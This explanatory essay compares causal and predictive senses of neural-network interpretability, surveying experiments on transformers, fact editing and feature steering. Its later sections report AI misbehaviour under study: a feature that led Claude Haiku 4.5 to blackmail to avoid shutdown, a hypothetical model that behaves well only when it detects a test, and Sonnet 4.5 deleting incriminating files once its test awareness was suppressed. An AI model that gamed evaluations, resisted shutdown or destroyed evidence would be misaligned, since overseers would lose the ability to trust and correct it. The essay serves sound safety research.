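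| Model and year of study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons they could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% |

In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the work but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one thing.

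Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also objects that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

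A tiny network illustrates this objection. Suppose one neuron means "the first input is on" and another means "the second input is on". Both labels are completely accurate, but the network might output 1 when both inputs are on, when at least one is on, or when exactly one is on. A person who knows only the labels can't tell which, because she doesn't know how the rest of the network combines the two neurons. The number of possible ways to combine them grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

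Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict when those neurons fire. Another model, given the descriptions, could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but it doesn't show whether they predict the network's output. The paper also traces how neurons affect each other and acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

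*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

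Such labels are hard to turn into a prediction because so many neurons are involved. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep the increase in error within that limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each word or piece of a word. If just 5% of the labels for 286,000 neurons were wrong, there would be about 14,300 wrong labels, and a person using them couldn't know in advance which errors would change the output.

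Cammarata expects a model's size to both help and hinder interpretation. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He may be right, but he says it is highly speculative that this could be most of what researchers need.

### Predicting by running the mechanism

Someone who knows the whole mechanism could run it to get the output. A computer finds the hash of "Hello" almost instantly, and that could arguably count as predicting it.

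Calculating a system's behavior in advance should sometimes count as predicting it. Astronomers predict eclipses by calculating where the moon will be. Similarly, an engineer who runs a copy of a lender's model tonight on tomorrow's first applicant only observes the copy's output, but she learns in advance what the original will decide. This works if she has the exact input beforehand, the system involves no chance, and the copy runs faster than the events she wants to predict. She still won't know what the model will do with applicants she hasn't thought of.

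Running a copy of a program also requires no knowledge of causes. A clerk who runs it gets the same answer as the engineer who wrote the code. If running a copy counted as prediction, every deterministic program would be perfectly interpretable in the predictive sense to anyone with a copy and a fast computer. SHA-256 would be as interpretable as the six-weight loan model, and the definition would no longer distinguish systems that people understand from systems that they can only run.

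The objection runs together two meanings of "can predict":

- *Prediction in principle* requires only that the mechanism M, the input x and the change c together determine the output: y = F(M, x, c). It doesn't matter whether anyone could do the calculation.
- *Prediction in advance by a limited person* requires her to give an answer ŷ within a time limit, before she sees the output of the system or a copy. Her answer must also be close enough to y for at least a share 1 − ε of some stated range of inputs and changes, where ε is the error rate she can accept.

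Complete knowledge of a deterministic mechanism makes its outputs predictable in principle, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict them in practice. Gall's definition requires prediction in practice, because it treats interpretability as the degree to which someone is able to predict, and all deterministic programs are equally predictable in principle. Kim and colleagues made the same choice when they required users to predict results "efficiently" as well as correctly.

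A defender of Gall could reply that the causal sense should have the same limits. Nobody could work out by hand in an hour which bits of "hello" determine the first digit of its hash, so perhaps she doesn't know the causes either. This is a reasonable point about the hash, where she knows what each step does to the next one but not what it does to the final code. But the two senses still differ for the linear model, where she knows exactly what each weight contributes to the score and lacks only the time to add everything up. They also differ for the logistic map, whose entire mechanism fits on one line. She can understand it completely and still be unable to predict the fiftieth value unless she knows the first to about 16 decimal places.

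## Experiments that test both in the same networks

The logistic map and the two adding programs show that it is possible to know a system's causes without being able to predict its outputs, and vice versa. Finding out how often this happens in trained networks requires measuring both in the same networks. Two groups did this in 2025 and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One found patterns that predicted a network's behaviour even when they worked against that behaviour. The other found that the best predictors were the parts that caused the network's answers.

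### Counting or nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

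| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `()))` | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | Testing only |

Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave each one 1,000 strings of the third kind. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. These 18 models can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misclassifies many of them.

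The two rules agree on familiar strings, so no one can tell from a model's answers to those strings which rule it will follow on new ones. Li and colleagues therefore examined the attention heads. Just before the model answers, each head spreads its attention over the characters of the string. In `())(`, the closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones only at the third character. Some heads consistently gave such characters more attention than other characters, or consistently less, so their attention showed where a string breaks the nesting rule.

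Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings went on to reject most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, since a network can also follow the nesting rule in other ways.

Li and colleagues compared this forecast with two others. Each score below is the chance that a model that follows the nesting rule ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In the last column, the forecaster was not trained on any model with the same number of layers and the same *weight decay* (a training setting that penalises large weights) as the models being ranked.

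| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Heads that track the nesting rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the training settings are familiar, they give the best forecast, even if no one examines the model's internals. For example, no single-layer model learned the nesting rule. When the settings are new, they are almost useless for forecasting, but the attention heads still help. General statistics that don't refer to nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, work at least as well as the heads. A forecaster can therefore use a model's internals without understanding what any head does.

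### When removing a predictor helps

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns, making every head spread its attention evenly. They distinguished two types of head:

- *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to the characters that break the nesting rule.
- *Sign-matching* heads do this only if the string ends with too many closing parentheses. Otherwise they attend more to the other characters.

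Models with violation-detecting heads and models with sign-matching heads both tended to follow the nesting rule. Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads follow it less, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average. Sign-matching heads therefore occur in models that follow the nesting rule, even though the heads interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

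This reversal depends on the researchers having sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't know. About a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. The experiment is good evidence that a part can predict a behaviour and hinder it, but it doesn't show that the heads used for the forecast generally hindered it.

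Ablation on familiar strings also revealed little about what the heads do on new ones. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Attention patterns matter a great deal on new strings, but a researcher who tested only familiar ones might conclude that they hardly matter. Backup parts may compensate on familiar strings and fail on new ones, but the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

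They repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. The training data again fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

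In 59 of the 79 models, an early head attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these 59 models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 models followed the rule in total. Predicting that only the models with such a head would follow the rule would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for predicting that every model would.

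Ablating these heads changed almost nothing. Average use of the main-clause rule rose by 0.2 percentage points with one ablation method and fell by 0.7 with another, and neither change was statistically significant. Every model still got all the familiar sentences right.

It isn't even clear that the heads detect the main auxiliary. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary always comes first, so a head that attended to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with a translation model. If all the doctors in its data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them could represent either "doctor" or "man". No familiar example could show which label is right, and the wrong label may fail on other data.

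### Checking whether the mechanism ran

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with a single language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be correct. They used five tasks:

- choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence
- saying whether an item's price falls within a given range
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU
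- following an instruction, in a test called UnlearnHP

The researchers then changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as adding typos or translating the prompt. These changes made the model less accurate. On the task with names, its accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the sentences.

Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions to check whether the model has used a mechanism that researchers already know about. In the task with names, the model has to work out whether the right name is the first or second one mentioned. The method has four steps:

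1. The researcher collects sentences that the model completes correctly, and uses distributed alignment search to find where it stores the position of the right name.
2. She runs the model on a new sentence. Suppose the right name is the first one mentioned.
3. She copies the stored position from this run into runs on several of the collected sentences. If the model really stored "first", it should now choose the first name in each of them.
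4. The more often it does so, the more confident she is that its answer to the new sentence is correct.

The main alternatives were the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer, and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows five of the ten altered tasks. Each score is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, and the confidence column shows the best of four versions.

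| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a distracting addition | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered tasks. Its advantage was smaller on the original tasks, and on MMLU it scored 0.785, below confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues think it did worse on MMLU because the subjects range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only mechanism they could use was the multiple-choice format the questions share.

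The method also did best on tasks where people need it least, such as judging whether a price is in a given range. Anyone can check that answer directly, so there is little need to predict whether the model will get it right. A forecast would be more useful on open-ended questions, but researchers know less about the mechanism there. The results also depend on how the swaps are scored. On prices with a new currency format, a version that compared only the first few words of the outputs scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

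Counterfactual simulation uses different features from the other methods and also uses them differently, so its success doesn't show that causal features are themselves better predictors. A fairer test applies the same method to different features. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the causal features, on the activations at the end of the prompt, and on activations that didn't carry the causal variable. Across the ten altered tasks, the probe on causal features beat both others on five, was about level with the better of them on four, and was behind it on one. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the probes on causal features and on the end of the prompt had almost identical scores. These results still favour causal features, but less decisively than 8 out of 10.

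Huang and colleagues compared each feature's interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well swapping the feature changes the output as the algorithm requires, with how well the feature predicted correct answers. The two generally rose together, but some features in early layers had strong causal effects and little predictive value, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right. For instance, a model might always read the price correctly but sometimes go wrong when comparing it with the range. Replacing the stored price would change the answer, so the price is a cause, but it wouldn't help predict which comparisons will fail.

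### Many models or many answers

Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each would follow. A feature useful for this prediction only needs to be more common in models that learned the rule, so it can be a harmless or even harmful by-product of learning it. Huang and colleagues instead compared many answers from one model. A by-product that is always present can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they needed something that varies from answer to answer and stays connected to the output when the prompt changes.

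Li and colleagues point out that other sciences also rely on correlations, and mention research linking red hair to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor comparing many patients could use hair colour to predict who will need a different dose, although dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change the dose they need. But to predict whether a particular patient will be in pain this afternoon, the doctor would do better to measure how much of the drug is in that patient's blood.

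The results are compatible because the sign-matching heads predicted behaviour without causing it, while the early-layer features affected behaviour but didn't predict mistakes. Predictors that are also causes still seem more likely to keep working when the inputs change, at least within one model. Neither study shows whether this holds across models, because Li and colleagues didn't test under the same conditions whether the heads that support a rule predict it better than the heads that hinder it.

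Huang and colleagues also predicted less than the predictive sense of interpretability requires, because they forecast only whether the model would be correct. Someone who knows the right answer can work out the model's output from a forecast that it will be correct, but can't tell from a forecast that it will be wrong which wrong answer it will give.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Gall's definition also covers changes to parameters, where causal knowledge ought to be most useful. If researchers know which part of a network stores a fact, they should be able to predict where to edit the network to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, could recall.

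To locate a fact they used *causal tracing*. When GPT-J reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to its representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

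If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

The researchers then edited the weights of one layer to make the model state something false, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

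Edits did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

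Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there may have been little variation in success for tracing effects to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing effects helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, the same condition that tracing uses, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more.

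Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. The first lender's model shows how this could happen. An applicant with h₁ = 30 and h₂ = 20 scores 50. Although h₁ contributes more, adding 10 to either value raises the score to 60. Someone who knows how much each value contributes therefore still doesn't know which would be better to change.

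"Does Localization Inform Editing?" argues that where a model carries a fact and where to edit it are different questions, but it doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing predicts what happens when someone restores activations, because that is the intervention it measures. The same causal knowledge can't be assumed to predict the effect of a different intervention, such as editing weights.

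### Better maps of the mechanism

A year later, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly confirmed this result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts in three newer language models and found that editing the parts identified by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model. But those methods measure only how much each part affects the final output. Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into two stages, in which some layers look up information about the subject and later parts turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues therefore edited only the lookup layers.

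In the main test, the researchers changed the sports that a model associated with 16 or 64 athletes, then asked about those athletes in a multiple-choice format that the edits hadn't used. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to see whether they would recover the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

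This is good evidence that knowing the stages of a mechanism can help predict which edits will last. But when the researchers tried to make models answer that everyone who plays a certain sport plays golf instead, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. The result also doesn't show that causal experiments are necessary, because Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers for the sports facts with probes, by checking at which layers an athlete's sport became much easier to read from the activations.

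Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence of where a behaviour is located in a model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this evidence can be weak. Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier study in which probes identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. With the original editing method, changing these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while changing 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

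The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit to each set of heads. Edits to random heads were often as effective as edits to the chosen ones, and as effective as retraining the whole model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found that editing any one of five was enough. The probes had not ranked any of these five highly. So the first comparison had mostly shown that the original edits suited the chosen heads better. The study covers only one concept in one model, but it fits the evidence that several separate circuits can do the same task.

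### Predicting which feature will steer a model

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of research notes, describes a more direct way to use a mechanism for prediction. The researchers worked with *features*, patterns in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out and that often correspond to recognisable concepts. People usually describe a feature by the text that activates it most and the words it directly makes more likely, but two features can look the same in both respects and have different effects.

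When a model answered the question "What is the color of grass?", two features related to green were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. Their connections to later features explained the difference. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for writing colours as computer codes. The researchers therefore predicted that suppressing the second feature would change the answer if someone asked for green's code. When they tested this, the model gave the code for blue instead.

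To see whether this works more generally, the researchers made 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the rankings as

normalised rank = (position of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

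| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked 2.4 out of five on average, compared with 2.8 for the activating text alone and 3 for guessing. The connections help, but a person using them would still often choose the wrong feature. Ten groups is a very small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes as preliminary.

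The researchers also tried the method on features related to desperation, in a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. It was also the only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when strengthened. The connections therefore identified the right feature, though one case isn't enough to establish how reliable the method is.

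### A competition to predict robustness

Most of these experiments used small networks, simple tasks or a few dozen features. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much harder test with models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition to solve difficult mathematics problems. Participants receive a problem and a model that solves it, then predict whether the model will still be right when the problem changes in a specified way. For example, the side lengths in a question about a triangle might change.

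The organisers planned to use 150 problems to develop methods and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this would give about 240 test cases. They tried two simple methods on a sample where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations reached 58.4% accuracy, and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69.2%. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points, but a better method could still improve on them substantially.

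The competition tests the predictive sense directly, because the winner is whoever predicts most accurately. A team could score well without finding the causes of a model's success, since the rules allow output probabilities and other statistics that can be collected without examining the mechanism. The results would be evidence about the causal sense only if methods that identify mechanisms predicted more accurately than methods that don't.

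The organisers' website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, listed an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. Štefánik and colleagues had planned to publish the final rankings on 1 December, but no results seem to have appeared by 5 December.

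## Which kind of interpretability a given purpose needs

Marschak held that economists need to know only as much about an economy's structure as their question requires. The same rule helps people choose between the causal and predictive senses of interpretability, since their purpose may be to use a system, challenge its decision, learn from it or judge whether it is safe.

### Relying on a system in stable conditions

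A mortgage broker who wants to know which of her clients the first lender will approve needs interpretability only in the predictive sense. The formula 2x₁ − 3x₂, worked out from past decisions, is enough.

Many users need even less. Someone who takes a pregnancy test can't predict the result, but she relies on it because such tests have usually been right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that careful checks of accuracy could likewise justify using a diagnostic AI program that nobody understands.

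It is hard to know whether conditions are still stable, but the broker can keep comparing her formula with the lender's decisions. If it is normally wrong for 1% of clients, the chance of six or more errors among 50 clients in a month is about 1 in 100,000, so that many errors would almost certainly mean that something has changed. She won't know what, but she can stop using the formula and start again. This approach is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly, but it is a bad way to find out that a system has become dangerous.

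### Contesting a decision

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 35 and doesn't get the loan. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which facts about her the lender used, whether they were correct, and whether correcting them would change the result. If her debt was really 10, her score should have been 50, so the error is worth disputing.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested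 that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For certain high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

US federal law has no general equivalent, but it has specific rules for credit. Under Regulation B, a lender must give a refused applicant the main specific reasons for the refusal, at least if she asks. The official commentary requires these to be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

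Under one method the commentary allows, the lender compares each part of her score with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 20. Her income adds 80 points where theirs adds 100, and her debt subtracts 45 points where theirs subtracts 60, so the lender should give income as the reason. If those applicants instead had an average income of 35 and an average debt of 10, the reason would be debt, even though the formula and her application are the same. A true reason can therefore be a poor guide to what she should change, and the European court's suggestion would be more useful to her.

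These rules require an explanation of how inputs cause a system's outputs, not a description of internal parts like h₁ and h₂. An auditor who can rerun the lender's model with altered applications can check the stated reasons without examining its internal parts, though a large model may have too many possible combinations of inputs to check them all.

### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists often want a model to teach them about something else, such as a disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the model's opacity is less of an obstacle to this than a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*.

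Two of her examples are deep networks that are about equally opaque. One learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network could add to what they knew. The other could, according to its creators, recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. They suggested that hormones before birth affect both faces and orientation, but there was little evidence for this, and the network could have been responding to grooming or pose. Knowing every weight wouldn't supply the missing evidence. The pneumonia model also shows that transparency isn't enough, since its rule about asthma was readable but misleading.

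Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that scientists have to understand a network to explain a phenomenon with it.

The skin cancer research supports part of this reply. In 2018 some of the same researchers reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. So good evidence that appearance is linked to cancer doesn't show that a particular network uses that link. But a researcher can find this problem by adding rulers to photographs or cropping them out, which changes only the input. Sullivan seems right that evidence about the world comes first, but scientists also need to know what the network responds to, and they can sometimes learn this without tracing its internal steps.

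### Judging behaviour that nobody has tested

A developer about to release an AI system wants to predict what it will do in situations she hasn't tried. Her goal is interpretability in the predictive sense, but she may not be able to reach it without the causal sense, because her test results could leave out a fact that is crucial to the prediction.

Suppose model A never destroys evidence, while model B refrains only when it detects a test. The developer begins by thinking A is nine times as likely as B. After testing, she should update as follows:

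new odds = old odds × P(test record given A) / P(test record given B)

If B recognises every test, both models are certain to pass them all. The fraction is 1, so the odds are still nine to one after a million tests. Li and colleagues' networks posed the same problem, since the rule they would follow on new strings couldn't be predicted from their answers to familiar ones.

Tests become informative if B sometimes fails to recognise them. If it misses 5% of tests and misbehaves in all of those, 100 tests have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. If it misbehaves in only 8% of the tests it misses, the chance falls to 33%. Better models also miss fewer tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic saying it decided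 not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested.

Looking inside the models could help tell them apart, because model B has to work out whether it is in a test. But model A might also recognise tests and behave the same way regardless, so the developer has to intervene on the representation of being in a test as well as find it.

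### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of them, it said that the scenario looked like a test. During training, the model had increasingly said that it was being tested, and some internal features related to fake content had grown stronger.

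The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness:

1. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were features, with labels like "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short texts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".
2. They ran the scenarios again while pushing the activations away from one of these directions throughout the text.
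3. They counted how often the model mentioned being tested and how often it misbehaved.
4. For comparison, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features.

They also used two other sets of scenarios, about sabotaging research and committing financial crimes.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
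| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the general scenarios. The random features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned tests and never made it misbehave, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance would have produced the same result.

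The experiment is well known for showing a rise from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports this rise and concludes that the original tests measured awareness of testing, not alignment. The system card supports a weaker conclusion. The highest result for any direction was 8–9%, and most of the others gave 0% or 1–5%. With 100 scenarios, a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate.

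The comparison with random features is also inexact. The random features had the same strength as the ten chosen features, but the researchers didn't equalise the strength of the four directions from pairs of texts. Google DeepMind reports that one of those four was the most effective direction.

It is also unclear what the researchers suppressed. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine awareness of testing with something about ethical behaviour, though it considers this unlikely given how the researchers chose the directions. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. It might have stopped treating the situation as a test, or the change might have damaged its reasoning. The unaltered model had refused without mentioning a test, so if the altered model did stop treating the situation as one, awareness of testing can affect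 behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no evidence of strategic deception and suspects that recognising a test just makes ethical principles more prominent. When suppressing this recognition did cause bad behaviour, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. This is more reassuring than deliberate deception, but either way the tests would make the model look safer than it is.

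Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested seems to explain only part of its improvement. Even with that awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, and the gap was large on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model also improved in tests it had no way of distinguishing from real use. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured (Fortune, 2025).

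### From the altered model to real use

The 8% is a rate for an altered model in an invented scenario. Real use may never put the model into the same internal state, so the figure isn't a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. To forecast that, researchers would have to assume that suppressing awareness makes a test resemble real use, and then check that assumption against the model's behavior after release.

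OpenAI's research gives a reason to doubt that models always behave better when they detect a test. The researchers studied models that often engage in *metagaming*, which roughly means reasoning about how someone will evaluate them. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The experiments suggest that this gap depends partly on the purpose a model attributes to the test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict the absolute rates.

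The effect of test awareness may also differ between models. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 therefore provided limited causal knowledge. It showed that certain internal directions affect behaviour in some tests, which the test record alone couldn't have revealed. It didn't show how the model recognises a test, how that recognition changes its decision, or how large the effect is in real use.

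### Whether prediction requires understanding

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is arguably impossible without understanding its internals. For models A and B this is close to a proof, provided that B never misses a test. But it is too strong as a general claim, because OpenAI's test scores helped predict which models would behave better in production, and Li and colleagues used statistics that didn't identify a mechanism to forecast which rule networks would follow. Understanding the internals may not be enough either. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods miss.

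In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to a more practical approach, partly because progress had been disappointing. It now judges research by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. Some of these tasks involve making predictions, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The team cites Sonnet 4.5 as a case where researchers got a useful result despite a very incomplete understanding.

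The best argument for this approach is the team's own experience. It had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, the networks that researchers use to pick out features, and had measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. The team expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but its tests showed that this was mostly wrong. In six months of improving reconstruction accuracy, it had learned little about whether the features were useful.

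Critics reply that people can pass such tasks without understanding anything. A researcher could try hundreds of directions and keep whichever one removes mentions of tests from a model's output, without learning what that direction represents. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do well on a test but fail on real deception. The critics also worry that if a method that reveals a mechanism has to outperform methods that ignore it and need fewer resources, researchers may abandon the first method before its advantages become clear.

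The team responds by choosing tasks that are about understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and four teams who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Three succeeded. But they could search the training data as well as the model's internals, so finding the goal didn't require tracing how the model pursued it.

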